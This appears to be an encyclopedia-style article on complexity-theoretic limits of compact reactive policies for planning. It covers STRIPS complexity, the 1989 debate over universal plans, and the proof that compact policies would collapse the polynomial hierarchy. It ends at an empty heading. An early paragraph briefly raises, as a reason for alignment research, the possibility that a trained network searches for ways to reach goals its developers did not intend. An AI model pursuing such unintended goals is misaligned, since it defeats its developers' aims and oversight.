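# Complexity-theoretic limits on compact reactive policies for hard planning problems

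## Planning problems, policies and measures of difficulty

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions that lead from a given situation to a desired one. Planning programs usually search through possible sequences of actions, working out their consequences, until they find one that reaches the goal. A reactive policy skips this search and maps the current state directly to the next action by a bounded computation, much as a thermostat maps a temperature to "on" or "off". For some planning problems, a small, fast reactive policy can solve every case. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, implies that other planning problems have no such policy, provided that certain unproved but widely believed conjectures are true.

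AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have a particular interest in these limits. Some argue that training on hard, long tasks favours networks that search internally before acting. Such a network might search for ways to reach a goal its developers did not intend, so researchers want to know whether a network without internal search could do the same tasks.

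### Planning instances

Most theoretical work on planning uses STRIPS, a language that takes its name from the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971. In the version that Bylander (1994) analysed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, an instance has four parts:

- a finite list of facts, each of which is true or false at any moment;
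- a finite list of actions, each with preconditions (facts that must be true, or must be false, for the action to work) and effects (facts that the action adds or deletes);
- an initial state, which is the set of facts true at the start;
- a goal, which names facts that must be true or false at the end.

Bylander's example has three blocks, A, B and C. At the start, C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a single stack with A on B and B on C, and only one block can move at a time. Twelve facts describe the situation: six of the form "A is on B", three of the form "A is on the table" and three of the form "A is clear", meaning that nothing is on A. The action that moves C from A to the table has two preconditions, that C is clear and that it is on A. The action adds the facts that C is on the table and that A is clear, and deletes the fact that C is on A. All other facts stay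 the same.

Three actions solve the instance when taken in this order: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. If A goes onto B before B goes onto C, B can no longer move, and if B goes onto C before C goes to the table, A ends up at the bottom of a pile of three.

The blocks world is a planning domain that fixes the kinds of fact and action, and an instance adds the particular blocks, an initial state and a goal. With b blocks, this encoding needs b^2 + b facts and b^3 − b^2 actions, so an instance with ten blocks has 110 facts and 900 actions, which fit in a few pages of text. Each fact can be true or false, so n facts describe up to 2^n states. Three blocks need 12 facts, which give 4,096 combinations, but only 13 of these are physically possible arrangements. For ten blocks, there are about 10^33 combinations and nearly 59 million possible arrangements.

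*Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2012) treats a planning instance as a short description of a very large graph. The states are points, the actions are arrows between them, and a plan is a path.

### Plans and policies

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, while a policy is a rule that maps the current state and the goal to the next action. The plan for the three blocks is useless if someone knocks the stack over halfway through, but a policy still gives a next action. Bäckström and Jonsson describe a reactive plan as a representation of many plans at once, one for each state from which the goal is reachable. Since 1987, planning researchers have also used the term "universal plan" for a policy that prescribes an action for every state.

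A small policy can produce a very long plan. One of Bäckström and Jonsson's constructions is a binary counter with n facts for the digits and n actions. Action i is possible only when digit i is 0 and all the lower digits are 1. It turns digit i to 1 and resets the lower digits to 0. Counting from all zeros to all ones takes 2^n − 1 actions, which is seven for three digits and more than a quadrillion for fifty. The plan for fifty digits is too long to write out, but the policy fits on one line because exactly one action is possible in every state before the last.

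Every solvable problem has a policy, since a lookup table can in principle have a row for every state. For ten blocks and a single goal, the table would have those 59 million rows. But the blocks world also has a short rule. A block is settled if it stands where the goal puts it (on the table, if the goal gives it no other place) and every block beneath it is settled too. If some clear block can move directly into a settled position, it moves there. Otherwise, a clear, unsettled block that sits on another block moves to the table. No block moves more than twice, and the rule works for any number of blocks. It works because, as Bylander also points out, one can always unstack everything and then build the goal stacks from the table up.

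A policy is compact if its size is at most polynomial in the size n of the problem description, growing like n^2 or n^3, for example, rather than 2^n. For the blocks world, the rule is compact but the table is not. Complexity theory can address whether a compact rule exists for every domain.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. For convenience, they mostly study yes-or-no questions, such as "does this instance have a plan?"

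P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as deciding whether a road map contains a route of under 100 kilometres between two towns. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. The standard example in the theory is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "x or not-y or z".

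A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP.

Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but the question was still open in early December 2026. NP-completeness does not give a precise running time. Until recently, many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT on n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the new algorithm does not help with some other NP problems, including the travelling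 salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2^n steps. Even for 3-SAT, the new running time is far above any polynomial.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. An example is deciding whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. PSPACE contains all of NP, because a program can try every candidate solution in turn and reuse the same memory. Researchers generally believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, though Bylander noted in 1994 that nobody had even proved that P and PSPACE differ.

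### Bylander's classification of planning

Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS instance has a plan is PSPACE-complete. One half of the proof shows that polynomial memory is enough. With n-bit states, a plan can have up to 2^n steps, too many to store, so the algorithm checks whether a plan exists without storing it. To find out whether state S leads to state T in at most N steps, it tries every state M as a midpoint and recursively checks whether S leads to M and M leads to T, each in at most N/2 steps. After about n halvings, only single steps remain, which are easy to check. The algorithm holds only about n states in memory at a time. Its running time is enormous, but PSPACE limits only memory.

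The other half shows that planning is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Bylander converted an arbitrary Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with polynomial memory into a planning instance. Facts represent the symbol in each memory cell, the machine's position and its internal state. Three actions reproduce each step of the machine, and the goal is the fact "accept". A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. Each action in this construction has at most two preconditions, all positive, and at most two effects, so planning is this hard even with simple actions.

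Planning becomes easier if no action deletes a fact. Facts then only accumulate, every useful action adds at least one, and a plan needs at most n actions. The problem is in NP because a plan that short can be checked in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete because it can express 3-SAT. For each variable, one action marks it as true and another marks it as false, and each requires the other mark to be absent. Further actions mark a clause as satisfied once one of its variables has a value that satisfies it, and the goal is to have every clause marked. The first choice for a variable cannot be undone, and a bad choice can make the goal unreachable.

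This construction relies on preconditions that require a fact to be absent. If actions delete nothing and all their preconditions are positive, no action can make another inapplicable. A planner can then apply every applicable action until no new facts appear, which takes polynomial time.

The results also depend on what counts as a solution. Any plan that works is a solution in satisficing planning, but optimal planning requires a shortest or cheapest one. Bylander's results for both, with plan length as the cost, are as follows.

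| Restriction on actions | Does any plan exist? | Is there a plan of at most k actions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No deletions | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| No deletions, only positive preconditions | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Only positive preconditions, one effect per action | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

A slightly modified blocks world falls under the last row. The rule for settled blocks finds a plan quickly, but the plan may not be the shortest. Bylander cites earlier proofs that optimal planning in the blocks world is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP).

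Bylander remarked that his classification applies equally to deliberative and reactive planners, since it concerns the problem, not the method. It also measures worst-case difficulty, that of the hardest instances of each size. Average-case difficulty, measured over instances drawn from a stated distribution, can be much lower. Fortnow makes this point about P and NP in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, where he writes that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

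### Circuits, advice and trained networks

The classes so far describe a single algorithm that handles inputs of every length. A trained network differs in that much work can go into preparing it before it receives any particular instance, and complexity theory has a model for this too.

*Circuits, Non-Uniform Computation* (Bun, 2023) defines a Boolean circuit as a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes output bits from input bits. For example, four gates can compute whether exactly one of two bits x and y is true. An OR gate computes "x or y", an AND gate computes "x and y", a NOT gate negates the second result, and another AND gate combines this with the first. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. A circuit can also serve as a policy. For one fixed goal in the three-block example, it would need twelve input bits for the facts and five output bits to name one of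 the 18 actions.

Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every size requires a family of circuits, one for each input length. P/poly is the class of problems solved by circuit families whose size is polynomial in the input length.

An equivalent definition uses advice, which is extra information that an algorithm receives along with its input. The advice may depend only on the input's length, and in P/poly it is at most polynomially long. Aalto University's *Computational Complexity Theory* lecture notes show why the two definitions agree. The advice can be a description of the circuit for the given input length, and conversely, a circuit can simulate an algorithm with its advice wired in.

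Bäckström and Jonsson stress that the advice only has to exist and need not be computable. For example, suppose the question about an input of length n is whether the n-th program in some fixed list of all programs ever halts. No algorithm can answer this for every n, but the answer depends only on n, so one bit of advice for each length is enough.

The weights of a trained network fit this definition closely. Training can take any amount of time, use any method and put anything into the weights, but the same fixed weights must then be used for every instance the network meets. If the weights have finite precision, one can write a pass through the network as a circuit whose size is roughly the number of arithmetic operations times a factor for the precision. A proof that a problem lies outside P/poly would therefore show that no polynomial-size family of such networks running in polynomial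 time can solve it, whatever the training method. Fortnow likewise attributes the difficulty of proving P ≠ NP to the need to show, among much else, that every possible set of weights fails on some NP problem.

P ≠ NP alone would not establish a limit of this kind. Arora and Barak (2012), in *Boolean circuits*, quote a remark by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton that one can imagine P ≠ NP being true while, for each input size, a very short and fast program handles every instance of that size. These programs would be hard to find, though long training might conceivably find them.

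To exclude this, theorists make the stronger assumption that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. The hierarchy is a series of levels, each a class of problems, between NP and PSPACE. An NP problem is to decide whether there exists a solution that passes a check. At the next level, the problem is to decide whether there exists an x such that, for all y, a check succeeds. An example is deciding whether there exists a circuit with at most k gates that, for all inputs, gives the same output as a given circuit. Each further level adds another alternation of "there exists" and "for all". The hierarchy collapses if all the levels above some level are equal. Most theorists think this unlikely, and Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that it would happen if P/poly contained NP.

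Nobody has yet proved that NP problems lack small Boolean circuits. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-generated proofs of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. The theorem implies that no polynomial-size circuit of this kind computes the permanent, a sum of products of matrix entries. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls VP ≠ VNP a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. He had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, and raised it to 96% after the new theorem.

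## The counting argument of 1989 and its critics

Marcel Schoppers coined the term "universal plan" for a method of controlling robots in unpredictable surroundings. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), he gave his planner a goal but no initial state. Since such a planner cannot predict what will happen, its plan includes a reaction for every anticipated situation. His doctoral thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), describes universal plans as an extreme kind of reactive plan, because they rest on no assumptions about the future.

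In Schoppers's test problem, a robot arm must build a tower of blocks, A on B on C, on a table where a baby is sitting. The baby knocks down towers, snatches blocks from the gripper and throws blocks at the robot. The robot may not touch the baby or snatch anything back. His patent *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method* (Schoppers, 1995), filed in 1992, presents the universal plan for this problem as a tree of conditions. The goal "A is on B" has an action, lowering the arm, and three subgoals: B is clear, the gripper holds A, and the arm is over B. Each subgoal has its own branch. The branch for "B is clear" applies when some block Y is on B, and its subgoal is to grasp Y, which requires that Y be clear. Before each action, the robot reads its sensors, follows the tree down to the subgoals it can achieve at that moment, and works on one of them. If the baby undoes a step,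 the condition becomes false and the same branch applies again.

### Ginsberg's count

Two years after the first paper, Matthew Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (*AI Magazine*, 1989) that universal plans are too big to build. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately, which rules out "think about what to do next" as an action. He ignored the work of designing the plan and asked only how large a Boolean circuit would be needed to hold it. His agent has *n* on-off sensors and *a* possible actions. He assumed that the sensors are independent, so that all 2^*n* combinations of readings can occur, and that the readings are enough to determine the right action.

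The circuit switches each of the a actions on or off, so there are 2^a possible responses to a situation. A policy assigns one response to each of the 2^n situations that n sensors can distinguish, so there are (2^a)^(2^n) policies. With three sensors and two actions, there are 4^8, or 65,536.

Ginsberg counted the circuits with g gates, where each gate has two inputs. A gate has four possible input combinations and outputs 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2^4 = 16 types of gate. Each of the 2g gate inputs can come from any of the g gates or n sensors, and so can the command for each of the a actions. Multiplying these choices gives at most 16^g (g+n)^(2g+a) circuits. Each circuit carries out only one policy, so if there are fewer circuits than policies, some policies have no circuit of that size.

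An agent with ten binary sensors can face 1,024 different situations. If it has a single action, which it either takes or does not take in each situation, there are 2^1024 possible policies, or about 1.8 × 10^308. There are fewer than 10^85 circuits with 20 gates, so fewer than one policy in 10^223 has a circuit that small. More than 96% of the policies need at least 63 gates.

That is still a tiny circuit, but the requirement grows quickly. Setting the two counts equal for one action gives these figures:

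| Sensors | Situations | Minimum gates for a typical policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 31,000 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | about 20 million |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | about 15 billion |

Ginsberg put the number of gates required for n sensors on the order of 2^n. For one action, the number is closer to 2^n divided by 2n, which is still exponential. By comparison, a circuit of n^3 gates would have only 64,000 gates for 40 sensors. Claude Shannon had made the same kind of count for switching circuits in the 1940s.

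Ginsberg also considered whether an approximate policy might be smaller, for instance one that moves the robot 1.5 inches where the exact policy moves it 1.6. He argued that coarser actions do not help, because even a circuit that only decides whether to act, as in the table, needs exponentially many gates in the typical case.

He accepted that a particular universal plan could be far smaller than the average one. In the extreme case, a sensor could report "take action 1 now", leaving the circuit nothing to compute. But he thought Schoppers needed to argue that the problems robots face have such small plans, and he doubted that they do. He pointed out that moving one chess piece by a single square can completely change the right move. Even dealing with the baby requires subtle decisions. After the baby has moved the first block twice, a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby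 in the bathroom, and the best choice could depend on whose baby it is.

### The fruitcake problem

Ginsberg's main example was the task of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 9! = 362,880 situations, and the policy needs an action for each. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for this task, but Ginsberg objected that its success was hardly surprising, because Nilsson had added sensors made for the purpose. One sensor reported how much of the word was already in place, and another reported which block to move first to clear a given block.

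The objection is weaker than it looks, because both reports from Nilsson's sensors follow from the ordinary facts about which block is on which. Finding how much of "fruitcake" is in place means starting at the table and checking at most nine blocks. Finding the block that must move first means following the pile up to its top. The sensors did some of the computation, but a circuit of modest size can do both tasks, and the rule for settled blocks described earlier needs little else.

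David Chapman, a graduate student at MIT, replied in the same issue with *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989), which presented a working program called Blockhead. He and Philip Agre had earlier built Pengi, a program that plays a video game, and Ginsberg had counted it among the approximate universal plans. Blockhead solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem, in which it must copy whatever stack is furthest to the right. Chapman demonstrated it in a world of 45 blocks, which has 45! (about 10^56) configurations, and it acts correctly in all of them.

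Blockhead has a visual system and a central system, which is a circuit of 152 gates. The circuit gets information about the scene only through a handful of markers, which are movable pointers to places in the image. The visual system reports whether each marker is on a block, on the table or in free space, what letter is on the block, and whether two markers coincide. The circuit can move a marker by a set distance, make it jump to the next object in some direction, place it where another marker is, or drop it on a block with a given letter.

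To copy a stack, Blockhead puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the table, and then moves it back up onto the lowest block. The marker jumps right until it can jump no further, which leaves it at the bottom of the stack to copy. Blockhead puts a second marker on another block with the same letter. If that block is under a pile, Blockhead moves a third marker to the top of the pile and puts the top block on the table, repeating this until the block it wants is clear. It then puts that block in place, moves the first marker up one block, and repeats the routine with the next letter. The copy is complete when the first marker moves up into empty space.

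Chapman gave two reasons, structure and state, why the count does not apply to programs like Blockhead. By structure he meant that real tasks are not arbitrary functions. Many inputs never occur, and a program can treat most of the others alike. Blockhead clears away a pile in the same way whichever blocks are in it, so it never distinguishes the vast number of possible piles. A database that records every "on" fact does distinguish them, and Chapman blamed this kind of representation for making the problem look hard. He added that Ginsberg's reasoning would also prove business data processing impossible, as well as vision, where the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

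He used "state" to mean memory. Ginsberg's universal plan always gives the same response to the same sensor readings, while Blockhead's next move also depends on where it has left its markers. Memory lets one small circuit do a long job in many short steps. The rule for settled blocks needs no memory between moves, but a circuit that applies it in a single pass must grow with the number of blocks. Blockhead's circuit stays at 152 gates because the program reuses them at each step and the markers carry the results forward. Higher piles take longer because they require more marker movements. Blockhead never compares possible futures, so it needs run-time computation but not search.

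The figure of 152 gates excludes the visual system, which does much of the computation when it finds a block with a given letter. Chapman admitted that it was unrealistic, since it read the blocks' positions from the simulation's data instead of from an image. He also called Blockhead a trivial system, written in one day for a trivial problem. By his own account, Pengi worked in only one domain, did not improve with practice and could not detect some kinds of new situation. He thought many tasks require plans, though he did not yet know how to study them.

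### Schoppers's defence

Schoppers (1989) answered on different grounds in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, describing a universal plan as a cache, or store of precomputed results. A larger cache speeds up reactions on average because it leaves less to compute on the spot. He considered both extremes of cache size undesirable and argued for using more space than Ginsberg would allow.

This makes the dispute a matter of degree, but it does not show that the store can be small enough to build. Ginsberg also doubted that caching addressed the part of the problem that takes the most computation. He cited a result from Schoppers's thesis that a decision tree cuts the time to find the stored reaction by about 30%, and remarked that most of the computation probably goes into deciding what to do when there is no stored reaction.

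In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) objected to the assumption that the sensors are independent. A block that is on the table, for example, cannot also be on another block. Schoppers therefore based his estimate on the number of possible states, w, and found that a plan should on average grow in proportion to w/log w. For the 59 million arrangements of ten blocks, that is about 2.3 million, ignoring constant factors. This is much smaller than a count of every combination of facts, but the same formula still gives far too large a plan for a world of 45 blocks.

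The universal plans Schoppers actually built for the blocks world were much smaller still, growing only as N^3 for N blocks, or 1,000 for ten blocks. He attributed the difference to variables. The branch "if some block Y is on B, grasp Y" covers every block that could be on B, while a plan without variables needs a separate branch for each.

His general formula expresses the saving as an exponent. Suppose each action has p preconditions, v of which introduce a new variable, and each variable can stand for b objects. Without variables, each of those v preconditions splits into b separate ones, so each node of the tree has p + (b − 1)v branches instead of p. Variables therefore shrink a tree of the same depth from w/log w to (w/log w)^x, where x = log p / log(p + (b − 1)v). With three preconditions, one new variable and ten objects, x is about 0.44, and the 2.3 million for ten blocks falls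 to about 650.

To get this saving, the robot must look at run time to see which block Y is before it can act. Blockhead's markers likewise pick out a block by its role, such as "the top of this pile", rather than by its name. Schoppers's estimate also relies on a domain where many objects behave alike. Variables might save much less in Ginsberg's chess example, where the exact position of each piece matters.

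### Arbitrary policies and actual tasks

Ginsberg's arithmetic is correct, but it applies to arbitrary functions. A typical policy in his sense is like a table filled in by tossing a coin for each situation, and the only way to write it down is to copy out the whole table. Policies for tasks that people can describe are extremely rare among these. At most 2^10,000 tasks have a description of 10,000 bits (about 1,250 characters), while 20 sensors and one action allow 2^1,048,576 policies. If each of those tasks has one preferred policy, all of those policies could have tiny circuits without noticeably changing the average circuit size. The count therefore cannot show that stacking blocks, chess or any other particular task needs a large circuit.

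The counting argument does not favour planning over reacting either. Ginsberg concluded that an agent must observe and think before it acts, yet he noticed that a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates. A computer with m bits of memory can start in at most 2^m different ways, so with fixed hardware it can carry out at most 2^m different policies, however long it runs. For arbitrary policies, a planner therefore needs as much memory as a table does. Ginsberg's answer was that people solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", and that a machine could presumably copy them. He called this argument delicate and granted that it depends on the world being predictable. Chapman used this concession against him, because a predictable world also makes small reactive programs possible.

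Planning does have an advantage on tasks with short descriptions. For such a task, a general planner plus the task description is always a small policy, but it may take an extremely long time to choose each action. A useful limit on reactive policies would therefore have to show that some specific family of tasks has no policy that is both small and fast. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) judged that the exchange between Ginsberg and Schoppers had not settled the matter formally. They proved a limit of this kind using complexity classes instead of a counting argument.

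The two sides were closer than the title of Ginsberg's article, which called universal planning an almost universally bad idea, suggests. He did not object to approximate policies for tasks such as video games, where speed matters more than careful thought. He also wrote that he would not argue against planning for all the reasonably likely contingencies, or even the "vaguely likely" ones. He objected to covering every situation in advance. An agent that meets something its designers did not foresee must either make a new plan or act within the limits of what they stored. In his rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished plans that specify an action for all situations from those that cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning, and he thought his critics accepted the distinction. Schoppers's patent similarly allows that the complete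 tree might take up too much memory in a complicated system, in which case the robot could regenerate the parts it needs while it runs.

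## The proof that compact policies would collapse the polynomial hierarchy

In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström (1996) encoded 3-SAT formulas as planning instances to get a limit for specific tasks rather than for Ginsberg's arbitrary functions. They proved that compact, fast policies for these instances would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Jonsson and colleagues published a revised and longer version of the proof in 2000.

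### The conditions in the theorem

The theorem concerns policies for a fixed set of actions and a fixed goal. Such a policy takes the current state and returns either an action or one of two signals, "done" and "give up". Jonsson and colleagues set these conditions:

- Every action that the policy returns is possible in the current state, and the policy returns "done" exactly when the goal is true.
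- If a plan exists from the current state, following the policy leads to the goal after a finite number of steps.
- One polynomial bounds the policy's size, its working memory and its time per action, whatever the actions and the goal are.

These conditions are modest, since the policy need not take a short route to the goal and may keep acting forever from a state that has no plan. The theorem states that unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, not every combination of STRIPS actions and goal can have a policy that meets all three conditions. The other conditions are easy to meet if the policy may have exponential size or unlimited time to choose each action.

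### One set of actions for all formulas

Bylander had translated 3-SAT into planning, but in his construction each formula has its own set of actions. Each formula could therefore have its own policy, which might store a satisfying assignment using one bit per variable. Jonsson and Bäckström needed a single set of actions for every formula with n variables, so that one policy would have to handle them all.

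With n variables there are 2n literals (each variable and its negation), and (2n)^3 = 8n^3 ways to fill the three places in a clause. The planning problem has one fact for each possible clause, which is present when the clause is marked. It also has two facts for each variable x, "x is true" and "x is false", both absent at the start. The actions are of the same two kinds as Bylander's. One kind gives a value to a variable that has none yet, and the other marks an unmarked clause that contains a true literal. No action deletes a fact.

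The goal is to mark all 8n^3 clauses. Only the initial state depends on the formula. Clauses in the formula start unmarked, and all others start marked. A plan exists exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause in the formula.

For three variables, x, y and z, there are 216 clause facts and six variable facts, which makes 222, and there are 552 actions. Take a formula with two clauses, "x or y or z" and "not-x or not-x or not-x". The count of 216 includes clauses that repeat a literal, and this one just requires x to be false. At the start, 214 clause facts are true and the other eight facts are false. Only six actions are possible, each of which gives a variable a value. Making x true allows the first clause to be marked at once, but x can never become false afterwards, so the second clause stays unmarked and the goal is out of reach. This plan works:

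| Step | Action | Clauses still unmarked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Make x false | Both |
| 2 | Mark "not-x or not-x or not-x" | "x or y or z" |
| 3 | Make y true | "x or y or z" |
| 4 | Mark "x or y or z" | None |

Adding two clauses that require y and z to be false would make the formula unsatisfiable. In the planning instance, this changes only two facts in the initial state. All 2^216 (about 10^65) sets of clauses over three variables use the same 552 actions and goal.

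Every action adds a missing fact, so a plan has at most 8n^3 + 2n steps, the total number of facts. The actual maximum is lower because each variable gets only one value and only the formula's own clauses need marking. In the example, the maximum is five steps.

### From a policy to a 3-SAT algorithm

Suppose that for every n there is a policy for these actions that meets the three conditions. The following algorithm then decides whether a formula with n variables is satisfiable:

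1. Write the formula as an initial state.
2. Run the policy on the current state and work out the state that its action leads to.
3. Repeat step 2 until the policy returns "done" or "give up".
4. Answer "satisfiable" after "done" and "unsatisfiable" after "give up".

If the formula has a satisfying assignment, a plan exists, so the policy must eventually reach the goal and return "done". If it has none, the goal is unreachable and the policy can never return "done". The policy also cannot continue forever, because it runs out of possible actions after at most 8n^3 + 2n steps. For 100 variables, the algorithm runs the policy at most about eight million times. Each run takes polynomial time, so the whole computation does too.

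The algorithm receives the policy as advice, which P/poly allows because the policy has polynomial size and depends only on n. (One can make n fix the input length too by writing each formula as a string of 8n^3 bits, one for each possible clause.) P/poly would then contain 3-SAT, and therefore all of NP.

The argument does not depend on where the policy comes from or how it works internally. Jonsson and colleagues remark that variables like those Schoppers used cannot change the result. Polynomial-size memory, such as Blockhead's markers, would not help either, because the algorithm can carry its contents over from one run to the next. Coin tosses would not help because, if a randomised policy found a plan for every satisfiable formula with a reasonable probability, a suitable fixed list of tosses for each n could be included in the advice, by a method Leonard Adleman published in 1978.

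The conclusion is about the worst case. If P/poly does not contain NP, any family of compact, fast policies fails on at least one satisfiable formula for infinitely many values of n. The argument does not establish how many formulas the policies fail on.

The difficulty does not depend on long plans. No action here deletes anything, so plans have polynomial length and deciding whether one exists is only NP-complete. Each action also has at most two preconditions.

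### Shortest plans and other plans

Two years before Jonsson and Bäckström, Bart Selman proved a related result in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity* (1994). He showed that the polynomial hierarchy collapses if compact, fast policies can always follow a shortest plan. But a compact policy might still reach the goal by a longer route, as the rule for settled blocks does in the blocks world. Jonsson and Bäckström's theorem covers policies that take any route to the goal.

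The distinction also matters for building policies. When a planner can find shortest plans quickly, a policy can run the planner in every state and take only the first action. Each action then brings the goal one step closer. Selman pointed out this method, and Jonsson and colleagues added that it can fail when the plans are not shortest plans. In a version of their example, the goal is to open a door with a lamp beside it. If the lamp is on, the planner returns "switch the lamp off, open the door", and if it is off, "switch the lamp on, open the door". Both plans work, but a policy that takes only the first action of each switches the lamp on and off forever.

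Compact policies exist for the blocks world, where finding some plan is easy but finding a shortest one is hard. In 2000, Jonsson and colleagues left open whether such policies exist for every class of problems with this property.

### Why the hierarchy would collapse

The last step of the proof is the Karp–Lipton theorem, which states that if P/poly contains NP, every level of the polynomial hierarchy above the second equals the second. The proof of the theorem turns a statement of the form "for all x there is a y" into one of the form "there is a circuit that finds y for all x".

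For example, a circuit D is as small as possible for the function it computes if, for every smaller circuit x, there is an input y on which x and D give different outputs. For any particular x and y, this is easy to check by running both circuits on y.

Suppose that small circuits for 3-SAT exist. For a fixed x, deciding whether a suitable y exists is an NP problem, so it translates into 3-SAT, and a small circuit can solve it. A somewhat larger circuit can find y one bit at a time. It checks whether there is a suitable y that begins with 1, sets the first bit to 1 if there is and to 0 otherwise, and then repeats this for each remaining bit, keeping the bits already chosen. If y has k bits, a chain of k copies of the original circuit is enough, and the result still has polynomial size.

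The statement "for all x there is a suitable y" is therefore equivalent to "there is a small circuit C such that, for all x, the output of C on x is a suitable y". If the original statement is true, the bit-by-bit circuit serves as C. If it is false, some x has no suitable y, so no circuit can output one. C's outputs are easy to check, so the proof does not have to assume that C is correct. In the example, C would take any smaller circuit and produce an input on which that circuit's output differs from D's.

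This reverses the order of "for all" and "there is", which is enough to collapse the higher levels. A third-level statement has the form "there is a w such that, for all x, there is a y". Reversing the order turns it into "there are a w and a C such that, for all x, ...", and w and C can be combined into a single object. The result is a second-level statement. Repeating the step reduces every higher level to the second.

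Jonsson and colleagues also cite a stronger version by Köbler and Watanabe, in which the hierarchy collapses to ZPP^NP. This is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve without error in polynomial expected time if it gets immediate answers to NP questions. It lies within the second level of the hierarchy, and theorists believe it is smaller than that level.

### One policy for every size

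If the same program had to serve as the policy for every n, assuming P ≠ NP would be enough to rule it out, because running the policy would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Jonsson and Bäckström's theorem rules out compact policies even when each n can have a different one. This requires the stronger assumption that NP is not contained in P/poly, because P ≠ NP could be true even if each input size had its own short, fast program for 3-SAT, a possibility Karp and Lipton considered.

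Bäckström and Jonsson proved a limit for a single program that holds even when every instance is solvable. In their construction, a plan must begin with one of two actions, one for proving that a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable and the other for proving that it is unsatisfiable. To prove the formula satisfiable, the plan sets the variables and then points to a true literal in each clause. To prove it unsatisfiable, the plan has to count through all 2^n assignments and point to a false clause in each. Only one of these proofs can succeed, so the first action of any working plan shows whether the formula is satisfiable. If a program could always find that action in polynomial time, P would equal NP. The initial state again selects the formula, so a compact, fast policy for each n would put NP in P/poly, and the argument needs only one run of the policy instead of millions.

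In this construction, too, a small program can print the whole plan for any single formula step by step. The program needs only one bit for the answer and, if the formula is satisfiable, n bits for a satisfying assignment. It computes each action quickly, even if the plan has more than 2^n steps. But under the usual assumptions, no compact policy covers all the formulas of a given size.

### The assumption in December 2026

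The AI-generated proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 did not establish that NP lies outside P/poly. The closest Boolean counterpart would be that polynomial-size circuits of very low depth, about (log n)^2, cannot count the solutions of NP problems. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), this is weaker than NP lying outside P/poly, and VP ≠ VNP does not imply even that. Circuits that only add and multiply may be much less powerful than circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. For instance, deciding whether a simple two-layer Boolean circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete, while a randomised algorithm can quickly decide whether an arithmetic circuit computes anything other than zero.

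Specialists disagree about how soon P ≠ NP will be proved. On November 25, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far away. On December 3, Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that he did not expect to see one in his lifetime, whether by a human or a machine. A proof of P ≠ NP would not prove the assumption about separate policies for each size unless it also covered circuits.

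The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis limits how strongly one can state the theorem. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in roughly 2^(n log log n/√log n) time, as Fortnow reports on Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another deterministic algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. A policy for the planning version of 3-SAT could run such an algorithm before giving each variable a value. On the usual assumption, a small policy for these problems therefore needs more than polynomial time, but subexponential time is enough.

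### Policies that recognise hopeless states

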